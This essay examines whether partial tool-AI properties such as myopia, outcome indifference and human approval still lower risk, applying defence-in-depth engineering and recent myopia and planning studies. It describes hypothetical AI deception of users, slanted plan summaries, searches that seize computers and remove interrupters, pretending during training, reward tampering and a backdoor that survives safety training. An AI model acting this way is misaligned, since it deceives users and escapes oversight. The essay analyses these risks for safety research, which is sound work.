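# Do imperfect tool-AI safety properties still reduce risk?

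## Tool AI and the charge that its safety was an illusion

Tool AI is a proposed design for advanced artificial intelligence in which the system computes and reports answers for people to use, but does not act to bring about outcomes. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm, contrast it with an agent, which chooses its outputs for the results they will bring about. A system that has no plans beyond the present question, no stake in what happens next and no way to act except through a person would seem to have neither a reason nor a way to work against its users. Since 2012 critics have replied that real systems have these safety properties only in part, or lose them as they improve. Even if the critics are right, it remains unclear how much safety an imperfect version of the properties still provides.

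### A map that shows the route and does not drive

The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that hoped to build "Friendly" AI, meaning an agent whose goals would remain safe for humanity at any level of intelligence. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his objection that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

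Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores several possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings, ask for another or ignore the map. On his account, the program doesn't maximise any quantity that would rise if the driver followed the route, so tricking people would not serve any goal of the program.

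Karnofsky then described the distinction in terms of instructions. A tool and an agent are both first instructed to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent is then instructed to carry out A, while the tool is instructed to summarise the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. Programmers can switch between these second instructions wherever they can separate the calculation from the action, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all modern software. For example, IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead list its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He suspected, without great confidence, that the same separation would be possible for general intelligence. He allowed that a tool might misread a question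 and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception in what it displayed.

Karnofsky's tool has no goals of its own, which separates it from the "oracle", an older idea that the institute had discussed. In those discussions, an oracle was usually an agent with its own goals, and people would lock it in a box and force it to answer questions.

Computer scientists use the word "agent" more loosely than Karnofsky does. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American, "In AI, we have, for decades, viewed all systems as agents". In Russell's sense, a route planner is a very simple agent, and Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents disappears. The narrower sense is more useful here because the safety worry is about systems that select outputs for their effects.

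Much of the current argument concerns predictors, which are models trained to give accurate probabilities or continuations. Examples include a weather model that gives a 70% chance of rain and a language model before further training with rewards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that shapes its predictions to influence events. For example, a predictor can forecast a fraud in detail without taking part in it.

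### What was supposed to make tools safe

The case for tools rests on three properties. Grouping them is a reconstruction, since they come from different writers and different decades.

Myopia means optimising only the present step or answer. For example, a phone keyboard ranks suggestions for the next word and never offers a poor one now to steer the sentence later. Karnofsky did not use the term, but his tool treats its data set as fixed, and people decide whether to collect more. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list a short planning horizon among the ways to reduce the danger from an AI system, because it limits the system's ability to form complex and dangerous plans.

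A system is outcome-indifferent if it has no preference among the states of the world its outputs could cause. A bathroom scale, for example, reports a weight but has no preference about whether its owner then goes on a diet. Karnofsky relied on this property when he said that the map has no reason to trick the driver.

Human mediation means that outputs affect the world only through a person who decides what to do with them. For example, pharmacy software flags a dangerous combination of drugs, and the pharmacist decides whether to hand over the medicine. Karnofsky's scheme replaces the instruction to act with a summary for the user.

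A system can have any of these properties without the others. A trading program might consider only its next order and still place it without anyone's approval. A system with long-term aims might act only through a person who approves every step, and devote its efforts to persuading that person. Losing one property therefore does not show that a system has lost the rest. Critics and defenders both tend to overlook this when they treat "toolness" as a single property.

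### Yudkowsky's reply and Bostrom's remark

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in 2012. His central complaint was that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase that doesn't specify a program. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scored every possible action and then reported the best one. Yudkowsky pointed out that no program can examine every action when the problem is general, so the plan it finds depends on how it searches. Reporting the plan is harder still, because a plan of any complexity has too many parts to show, and the program needs a rule for choosing what to tell the user.

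If the rule favours whichever explanation brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts, the program models a human mind and selects outputs for their effect on it, as an agent does. If the rule instead favours whichever explanation leaves the user best off, a useful falsehood can rank above the truth. Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a forum commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient, in despair, chooses to die. This makes the prediction true and ends the disease without any spending on treatment.

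He also doubted that human approval would be much of a safeguard. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a future system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify even that the protein folds as the system predicts, and would have to take the answer on faith. He also argued that advice is not the natural form of software. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, because asking would be more trouble than it was worth.

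Yudkowsky's reply shows that calling a system a tool does not make it safe, but he did not conclude that tools are as dangerous as agents. He accepted that a planning system without the power to act might turn out to be the best design, and he wrote of a "risk gradient" between sending plans through humans and letting the system carry them out. He added that he had not got far in stating precisely what people gain, and how much, when a human approves a suggestion.

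The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that the apparent safety of a tool AI "may be illusory". The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the passage at length. Bostrom argued that programmers increasingly state a formal criterion of success and let software search for a solution that meets it. A sophisticated search has to plan its own work, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. One plan that would raise the chance of success is to acquire more computers and remove anyone who might interrupt. Bostrom wrote that software starts to find plans like this once its cognitive abilities are high enough. He concluded that it would then be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see which criteria determine its output.

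This argument claims only that the outcome is possible, hence the word "may", and it depends on how wide the search is. Google Maps searches only among roads, so none of its options involves disabling the driver. Human mediation doesn't prevent Bostrom's scenario because the user approves only the final answer, and nobody approves the steps the software takes to reach it.

### Three different charges

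Critics of tool AI make at least three accusations, and each has a different consequence for the value of the properties.

One objection is that tool AIs never had the claimed safety properties. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, against him. The essay supposes that Google constantly runs experiments on the map's users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. Many drivers follow the directions blindly, which changes congestion, and the new congestion feeds back into the map as data. On this view the map is a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. If that is right, the map has no tool-AI safety properties that could reduce risk. But the essay infers the experiments from how Google generally works, and it describes a commercial loop around the program. The code that scores routes may still give no weight to where the driver ends up, even if the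 managers who choose between versions of the product do. The objection therefore depends largely on whether "the system" means only the code or also the company's process for choosing versions.

Another view is that the properties were real but partial. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, gives an easy case for human mediation, in which a tool asked to prevent human suffering offers one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases, and a person chooses between them. But *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* reports a worry of Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, that the tool's summary of a plan may omit the drawback that matters or present the plan in the most attractive light. The essay adds that users check less as they come to trust the tool. Its author had also considered the danger of agent-like behaviour inside tools mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, a language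 model trained only to predict text, proved able to play the part of agents. These are gaps in the protection, and how large they are is an empirical question whose answer could differ from one system to the next.

Bostrom's argument leads to the charge that the safety properties of tool AI disappear as capability grows. A weak system might be a tool in every respect while a stronger one with the same architecture is not, and years of safe behavior by the weak system would then be poor evidence about the strong one. This is the most damaging of the charges, because the protection would end just when an error could do the most harm. Even if the charge is correct, the properties could still be quite valuable until then.

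### Predicting text and being rewarded for results

In 2012 this question concerned hypothetical machines. It came to concern real ones when companies changed how they train their models. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which engineers give a model a large, fixed body of text and have it assign probabilities to each next token, a word or piece of a word. If the model gave the actual token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce such penalties. Predictions cannot change the text, so no adjustment favours a prediction for its effect on a reader. Pretraining on a fixed text thus comes close to what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, meaning that the updates do not depend on the effects of deploying the model's outputs. The resulting model may still be harmful. People write in pursuit of goals, and sometimes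 to deceive, and Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a model which learns to imitate such writing also picks up human drives such as self-preservation.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as repairing a program over hundreds of steps, and an automatic test or a human rater scores the result. Training then makes the steps that preceded a high score more likely. This works against myopia, because an early step that achieves nothing by itself is still reinforced if it helped later on. It also works against outcome indifference, because it favours outputs that bring about one state of affairs over another. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two early cases. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and became superhuman only when it played against itself to win. YouTube moved from predicting the next video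 to a recommender that learned from rewards, and a lead developer said in 2019 that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

By 2026 this kind of training had reached the most capable general models. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a move from chatbots that answer one question at a time towards agents that receive a goal and work out how to achieve it. They also say that developers of current frontier models, unlike those of the predictor they favour, reward predictions for their downstream effects. Lu and Bengio advocate a rival design, so their account of the mainstream is brief. But if they are right about the direction, developers now decide how much myopia and indifference a system keeps each time they choose how to train it, and they give some up for better results.

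Scientist AI, the rival design, is a modern form of the tool idea. At its centre is a predictor that learns from a fixed data set in which most texts appear as claims that somebody made. "The company stated that its product is safe" counts as evidence that the company said so, but leaves open whether the product is safe. Separate software proposes actions, and a guardrail blocks those for which the predictor's estimated risk of harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training could enlarge that share. They argue that both quantities are small but have not measured either, and their analysis does not cover misuse or honest mistakes.

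The leading proposal of this kind is therefore already framed in terms of probabilities, whereas Karnofsky spoke of category errors. Lu and Bengio place it within "defence in depth", the use of several barriers so that harm requires all of them to fail. They have in mind a purpose-built predictor surrounded by other controls. Neither paper argues that the imperfect myopia, weak indifference and hurried human approval of ordinary systems should also count as barriers. That further claim borrows its reasoning from safety engineering.

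The dispute is about whether imperfect safety properties still reduce risk. Defenders concede that no system in use is wholly myopic, wholly indifferent to outcomes or wholly dependent on a careful human. They hold that a system with these properties in part will still cause serious harm less often, or cause less of it, than an equally able system that lacks them. Examples of the properties failing therefore don't refute this claim. Critics have to show that the difference is negligible, that it will vanish as systems improve, or that people who rely on the properties will take on more risk than the properties remove.

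## Why a leaky barrier can be worth having

Engineers who run dangerous plants seldom expect one safety measure to stop every accident. A fuel depot, for example, might have a fuel gauge on each tank, an alarm for high levels, a wall to contain spills and an evacuation plan. Each of these fails now and then, but the depot is reasonably safe because they seldom all fail at once. Nuclear engineers take the same approach, known as defence in depth. They want the reactor to run reliably, but they also install monitoring and prepare for emergencies in case it does not.

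The argument that imperfect tool properties still reduce risk applies this reasoning to AI systems. Whether the reasoning holds for AI depends on how engineers combine unreliable barriers and which barriers they refuse to count as protection.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason pictured protections against accidents as slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that protection fails. A hazard that gets through one slice will usually be stopped by the next, so an accident normally happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

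Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this model to AI. They contrast it with what they call the unitary model, the search for a single technique reliable enough to make AI safe by itself. They think defence in depth has become the more prominent view, and note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

The value of an added safeguard depends on when it fails as well as how often. If a company has a safeguard that fails in 10% of dangerous situations, adding another that fails in the same 10% gains it nothing. If it instead added one that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, both would fail in only 5% of dangerous situations. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable techniques that share their weaknesses with all the others. An imperfect tool property could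 therefore be valuable if it fails in different situations from the other safeguards.

### Preventing an accident and limiting its damage

Some barriers prevent an accident, while others limit the damage once it has happened. British guidance for fuel depots treats the two separately. The Process Safety Leadership Group published the guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, in 2009, after a tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England and the cloud of fuel vapour exploded. It advises companies to think of each scenario as a bow-tie diagram. The knot in the middle is the moment when fuel escapes. The left side shows the possible causes and the barriers that could stop them from causing a spill, such as a high-level alarm. The right side shows the possible consequences and the barriers that could reduce them, such as a wall around the tank or an evacuation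 plan.

Buncefield also showed how hard it is to estimate severity. According to the guidance, before the explosion people would probably have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause, at worst, a fire that killed one person on the site. Companies must now assume that an overflow could cause an explosion powerful enough to damage occupied buildings. An accident can also destroy the barriers meant to contain it. At Buncefield, some of the barriers against pollution failed during the fires, and contaminated water escaped.

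### How engineers add up unreliable barriers

Chemical and fuel companies often use a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Several companies first developed it in-house, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026). According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) in its *Overview of conditional modifiers*, engineers estimate how often each cause occurs, how likely each barrier is to fail and how severe the consequence would be, following conservative rules to make and combine these estimates.

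The central quantity is a barrier's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on an occasion when people need it. Engineers call such an occasion a demand. If a smoke alarm has a flat battery one day in ten, and fires are equally likely on any day, its probability of failure on demand is at least 0.1. With independent barriers, the expected loss is:

**expected loss per year = *f* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ) × *S***

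Here *f* is the number of demands per year, each *p* is one barrier's probability of failure on demand, and *S* is the severity, or the loss when every barrier fails. The formula in the British guidance does not multiply by *S*. Instead, companies calculate how often each cause would lead to the harm, add up these frequencies, and compare the total with a target frequency for harm of that severity. Multiplying by *S* gives an average yearly loss, which makes it easier to compare designs.

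*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft of the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. A chemical reactor depends on cooling water. If the supply fails, pressure can rise until a column bursts and releases flammable vapour. The plant has lost its cooling water once in 15 years, and the engineers cautiously assume a rate of once every 10 years, or 0.1 times a year.

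They then consider what else would have to go wrong. Careful control of electrical equipment reduces the chance of a spark to 0.1. The automatic control system, which should shut off the steam that heats the reactor, has a 0.1 chance of failing, and so does an alarm that tells an operator to do the same. Because the plant restricts access, the chance that somebody is nearby is also 0.1. A relief valve that should release the pressure has a 0.01 chance of failing. Multiplying these probabilities by the yearly frequency gives 10⁻⁷, or one such accident in ten million years.

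The reactor can also overheat because the steam control breaks. The automatic control system is a barrier against another cause of overheating, but the engineers don't count it here because its failure started the problem. With the other figures unchanged, the estimated frequency rises tenfold, to one accident in a million years.

### Three barriers that each fail half the time

Tool-AI safety properties are unlikely to be as reliable as a relief valve, so it is more useful to consider much less reliable barriers. Suppose a hazard arises eight times a year and each available barrier fails half the time.

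| Barriers | Chance that all fail | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8 |
| One | 50% | 4 |
| Three, independent | 12.5% | 1 |
| Three that always fail together | 50% | 4 |

If each accident costs £1 million, three independent barriers reduce the expected loss from £8 million to £1 million a year. Three barriers that always fail together reduce it only to £4 million, the same as one barrier alone. In a more extreme example from Dung and Mai, ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases, but if their failures were perfectly correlated, they would all fail in 10% of cases.

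The simple product applies only when barriers are independent. Otherwise, the chance that all three fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*, times the chance that the third fails *given that both others have failed*. For the barriers in the bottom row of the table, this is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, the same as for one barrier alone, so a shared cause of failure can make an extra barrier worthless.

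Even if barriers tend to fail together, adding one does not in itself increase the risk, because the chance that all the barriers fail is never greater than the chance that the best one fails. An additional barrier can increase the expected loss only by changing something else in the formula, for example if people weaken another barrier because they trust the new one, or take on more dangerous work. Critics who show only that the tool properties fail together have therefore shown that the extra properties add little. They would need a separate argument to show harm, one about how people or systems respond to the properties.

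### What a barrier must do to earn credit

Engineers do not include every barrier in the calculation. Under the draft standard that Frederickson reproduces, a barrier counts as an independent protection layer only if it reduces the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90% of the time. It must also meet four further conditions:

- **Specific:** its sole purpose is to prevent or limit one hazardous event, such as a fire or a toxic release.
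- **Independent:** it does not depend on the other barriers against the same danger.
- **Dependable:** people can count on it to do its job, and its designers have dealt with both random breakdowns and systematic faults.
- **Auditable:** people can test it regularly to confirm that it still works.

The relief valve in the reactor example meets these conditions. Workers remove and test it every year, and in 15 years they have never found it blocked.

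The draft standard treats people as less reliable than good equipment. It lists a typical failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, ten times that of a relief valve. In the reactor example, the engineers accept this figure because an operator is always in the control room and the alarm runs on a different controller from the automatic temperature control. The draft lists 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, but between 0.5 and 1 for a person under stress. A stressed operator may therefore be no more reliable than the barriers in the table that fail half the time.

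Even 0.1 could be too optimistic for a person who approves an AI system's outputs. The reactor operator hears an alarm and knows to shut off the steam, whereas someone reviewing a long piece of code usually has no alarm and must first notice that anything is wrong.

A barrier that fails half the time would earn no credit under these rules. Three such barriers would fall short even if fully independent, because together they reduce the risk eightfold and the minimum is tenfold. They would still prevent seven of the eight accidents in the table. The rules are strict because engineers use the method to decide whether a plant needs more protection. If they overrate a barrier, they may leave out another one that the plant needs, whereas ignoring a weak barrier only means that the plant is somewhat safer than they calculated.

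The tool properties of today's AI systems would probably fail this test. Myopia in a model that learned to predict text is a by-product of its training, and engineers did not design it to prevent a particular accident. The properties are also not clearly independent, because training a model on outcomes can weaken both its myopia and its outcome indifference. Testing them is harder still, because a capable AI system might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, whereas a worker can take a valve off a pipe and see whether it opens. So a developer has no good grounds for leaving out another safeguard because its model seems myopic, though it may still have good reason to keep the model myopic.

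### The argument in four premises

The following case for keeping imperfect tool properties is a reconstruction that combines claims from several writers with the reasoning of safety engineers.

1. No available measure is certain to prevent serious harm from a capable AI system.
2. Each tool property, where it holds, blocks some routes to harm.
3. Some of this blocking survives on the occasions when people need it.
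4. Keeping the property does not raise the risk by another route.

Therefore, keeping an imperfect tool property lowers the expected harm.

Few people dispute that any safety measure can fail. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a language model with a hidden trigger, a phrase in its instructions that made it misbehave. Three standard kinds of safety training, even in combination, could fail to remove the behaviour. Dung and Mai add that every technique depends on people who write code and on devices that can break, so none can be perfectly reliable. The case for imperfect barriers needs this premise because a partial barrier would be pointless if a perfect one were available.

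The claim that each property blocks some routes to harm also has fairly good support. Karnofsky imagines a "short-sighted" system in his Cold Takes essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. It wants power, but only over the next few hours, so it would have no reason to behave well today in the hope of gaining more power next month. Myopia would thus block one of the most worrying routes, in which a system deceives its developers until it is too powerful to stop.

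David Lindner, an AI safety researcher, makes a more modest claim about a form of myopic training he has worked on. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that it "doesn't prevent all bad behavior", because a model can still seek approval by bad means within a single step. He and his colleagues want it to prevent plans that take several steps, such as tampering with the reward signal now to score highly later. The method aims to block only some kinds of bad behavior, which is all the premise requires.

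The best support for outcome indifference comes from Dung and Mai's comparison of seven safety techniques. They ask whether each technique would fail if models learned early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals. They judge that training on human ratings would be vulnerable, because a model could pretend during training and behave differently once in use. They judge that Scientist AI, the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose, would not be, because a system without goals of its own has no reason to pretend. They still warn that a very capable chatbot without goals might manipulate people, or that people might misuse it. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. Scientist AI is also purpose-built, and an ordinary model with only weak indifference may be much less resistant to this failure.

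Human mediation blocks the simplest route to harm, in which a system carries out a plan that any attentive person would have rejected. It does little against a plan whose danger the person cannot see.

Critics mainly dispute that the barrier will hold when it is needed. A model might be myopic in 99% of its conversations and still have a high probability of failure on demand, if the remaining 1% are the conversations in which it could do serious harm. Greater capability might make this worse, since a system able to cause a catastrophe might also no longer be myopic.

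Critics also dispute the premise that keeping a safety property adds no risk elsewhere. People who believe a system is a harmless tool may give it more access or check it less often. The argument still holds if this added risk is smaller than the risk the property removes.

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that a system with the property is safe enough to use. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10% would be an enormous benefit, but no regulator would approve a chemical plant with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

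### Lower probability, lower severity and more time

A partial property can help in three ways, and people who argue about its value often have different ones in mind.

A leaky barrier may still make serious harm less likely. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman defend a version of this view in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They distinguish AI systems with short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software that people can judge on its merits, from systems that plan their own strategies over years. They think a powerful long-term planner would have to outdo people aided by powerful short-term systems, not the unaided humans that many discussions of AI takeover imagine.

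In the discussion below the essay, a commenter objected that training for short-term goals could still produce systems that secretly have long-term ones. Edelman replied that this would have to happen "all the time", not just often, to defeat the essay's argument. He also accepted that the argument should change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe but doesn't rule catastrophe out. A partial barrier can therefore be useful, because people would still have help if even some of the systems really had only short-term goals.

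The commenter agreed that occasional deception would be much less dangerous than constant deception, but said people might be unable to tell which systems were deceptive. If the honest systems were also less useful, developers who chose whatever worked best would choose the deceptive ones. A barrier that fails at random half the time halves the risk, but this one would fail more often as developers selected for performance. Edelman's reply is therefore persuasive only if developers can recognise at least some of the systems that have remained short-term.

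A partial property may also make harm less severe. Karnofsky's short-sighted system might still grab what power it could within a few hours, but it would have no reason to spend months quietly gathering resources. He also imagines "unambitious" systems, whose unintended goals are easy to satisfy, so they behave strangely but don't try to defeat humanity. Human mediation could limit damage too. If a person must approve every payment, a faulty system can lose money only as fast as that person approves payments, which leaves time for somebody to notice. These reductions are plausible, but nobody has the accident records to quantify them, and Buncefield shows that even experienced engineers can misjudge the worst case.

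Finally, a partial property may gain time. Suppose again that a barrier fails half the time, independently on each demand. On average, it first fails on the second demand. With three independent barriers of this kind, all three first fail together on the eighth demand, on average. This delay matters most for a catastrophe from which people could not recover. Over ten demands, one such barrier would almost certainly let a catastrophe through, and three independent ones would have about a 74% chance of doing so. Weak barriers therefore mostly delay such a disaster, unless people use the time to build better ones.

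A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay saw value in narrow systems, which pursue well-defined, short-term goals even if they are highly skilled. The commenter thought a deliberate focus on them, together with other considerations in the essay, could significantly delay the point at which misaligned AI becomes fatal, though not indefinitely.

Karnofsky suggests how people could use the time. He discusses three hopes: learning to read what goes on inside AI systems, having AI systems check one another, and "limited AI", which includes myopic systems. Limited systems might do a lot of research on making less limited ones safe. They might also produce convincing demonstrations of the dangers, or repair security flaws before a dangerous system can exploit them. But he warns that the same systems could speed up research on making AI more powerful. If developers used them mainly for that, the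 delay would shrink and the safety work might not be ready in time.

Any delay also depends on developers sticking with limited systems. Karnofsky guesses that systems without limits will eventually be more powerful and more useful. If he is right, a developer that keeps the limits will incur what researchers call a safety tax, a loss of performance, money or time in return for safety. Even a small tax can matter. Another commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that long-term systems might have only a mild advantage, comparable to 50% more computing power, but that almost everyone would still switch to them.

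Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin*, he sees no way for everyone to stick to safe, weak problems, and argues that failing on the first really dangerous attempt would be fatal. If he is right, one careful developer cannot give the world much more time, because a less careful one will build the dangerous system anyway. The careful developer could still make its own systems less likely to cause harm, or limit the harm they cause.

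## Leaky myopia: how short-sighted systems come to serve later steps

Myopia looks useful as a barrier because it would remove the motive for patient deception, as in Karnofsky's example of a short-sighted system. But developers cannot install it directly. They choose a training procedure, which produces a network, which in turn produces behaviour. A system can be short-sighted at one of these levels but not at the others.

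### Training, computation and behaviour

Researchers use "myopia" for three things. Myopic training gives a step no credit for rewards that arrive later. For example, a developer training an assistant to write emails scores each draft immediately and doesn't change the score when the reply arrives. Myopic computation means everything a network computes at a given step serves that step's output. Myopic behaviour means a system never accepts a worse result now to get a better one later.

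In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Evan Hubinger and a co-author describe a system that imitates a person and puts no weight on the future. Such a system would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later. They warn that any imperfect imitation would still be unsafe.

Myopic training does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Suppose a chess teacher marks each move as soon as the pupil makes it and ignores the result of the game. If the teacher gives high marks to moves that will win the game ten moves later, the pupil has to learn to think ten moves ahead.

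Even so, ordinary training on a fixed set of questions and answers tends to favour short-sighted systems. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made a later question much easier. Training would penalise the parts of the network that gave the worse answer, but it would credit every part that helped to answer the later question, including parts that had done nothing to make it easier, which Demski compares to parasites. Over time, the parts that gave worse answers to help with later ones would weaken, and parts that simply answered each question well would replace them. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward accepting a worse result now for a better one later.

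Demski allows for an exception if training produces an inner optimiser, a part of the network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. An inner optimiser could give short-sighted answers throughout training and still have longer-term values, because training acts only on the answers. In general, a selection process that takes no account of something can still produce agents that do. Natural selection, for example, has no foresight, but it produced squirrels that bury nuts for the winter. Demski calls these ideas "very rough intuitions", and the essay contains no experiments.

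### The myopia gap

Researchers can measure myopic computation more directly. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes a text one position at a time. At each position it computes internal values called hidden states, which it can reuse at later positions. By 2024 several teams had found that hidden states contain some information about tokens further ahead.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help with the present token because it will help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the present token, and some of this turns out to be useful later. Pre-caching is like chopping extra onions for tomorrow's soup, while breadcrumbs are like making soup from today's leftovers.

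Ordinary pretraining encourages pre-caching because of the way it adjusts the network. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position *j*, and let θᵢ be the network's parameters as it uses them at position *i*. The direction of each adjustment depends on this sum:

**∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ**

Where *j* equals *i*, the term improves the prediction at the present position. Where *j* is greater than *i*, the term changes the present computation to improve a later prediction. Wu and colleagues trained some models without these later terms. They call a model myopic if its computation at each position is the best one for that position's own prediction, given what the earlier positions supply. They then define the cost of this restriction:

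**myopia gap = (lowest loss of any myopic model) − (lowest loss of any model)**

The gap can't be negative, because the myopic models are a subset of all models. If the gap is small, a network can do nearly as well without preparing for later tokens.

Wu and colleagues first checked that a transformer can learn to pre-cache. They generated sequences of random numbers in which the correct output was sometimes a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. A small network can easily compute one sine as each number arrives, but it has difficulty computing ten at once. When the task required the sum 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given an error of 1.26. The ordinary model pre-cached even when the task required the sum only 1% of the time.

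The difference was much smaller with real text. The researchers trained versions of the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2 from scratch. The last column of the table gives each loss as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a reader just as uncertain.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 30 |
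| No access to earlier context | 5.33 | 206 |

Access to earlier context reduced the loss by 2.05 under ordinary training and by 1.93 under myopic training. The estimated myopia gap is therefore 0.12, and the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit. Most of the information this small model used from earlier positions was breadcrumbs, meaning it was computed for the predictions at those positions and also helped with later ones.

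The researchers also trained a version that could use all its computation for the present token while receiving hidden states from the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model was giving up very little accuracy on the present token to prepare for later ones.

Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two methods grew with model size. However, the researchers lacked the data to train these models from scratch, so they continued training from checkpoints that ordinary training had produced. Part of the gap may therefore come from switching methods midway.

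Pre-caching, in which a model learns to prepare information for later predictions, is a fairly mild leak in myopia. The text in pretraining is fixed, so the model gets no reward for steering it towards something easier to predict.

### Planned rhymes

Once a model writes its own text, information about later words could also shape the words before them. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the result. Given the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found an internal feature for "rabbit" that influenced the model before it reached the end of the line. When they altered the feature, both the rhyme and the words leading up to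 it changed.

Hanna and Ameisen think researchers should say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and also to produce earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from the model's hidden states is not enough, in their view.

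They tested this in Qwen-3, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model that writes "an" must already represent the noun in some form. The two smallest models always chose "a", the middle two did better as size increased, and the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Performance on the "an" examples fell when the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun, and rose when they amplified those features in cases where a model had failed.

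In this task the models planned only a word or two ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also had the Qwen models complete 985 couplets, and the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. These models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the largest seldom adjusted the rest of the line to lead up to it.

Later experiments found a similar difference between having information and using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict the second line's rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. In all three families, the signal was stronger in the larger models. But in general text, the same method predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

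Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept using the last word of the first line. Both are larger than Gemma and come from other model families, yet they made less use of the information at the line break. The Gemma estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a wide margin of error (48% to 78%), but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

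The broadest evidence comes from *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Pushing the models' internal states towards a chosen rhyme or answer changed both the target word and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen's couplet experiment measured something different, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with this one. A model may be able to prepare for a word that researchers impose on it, but seldom do so without intervention. Hanna and Ameisen found much the same when they steered models towards chosen words in prose.

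The trend that Wu and colleagues reported has therefore held only partly. Larger models usually contain more information about what they will write later, but whether they use it depends on the model family and the task. None of these studies covers the largest models in use in 2026. Planning a rhyme is also very different from pursuing an aim over weeks. But the studies do show that training a model to predict the next token doesn't confine its computation to that token.

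### Short-sighted training for agents

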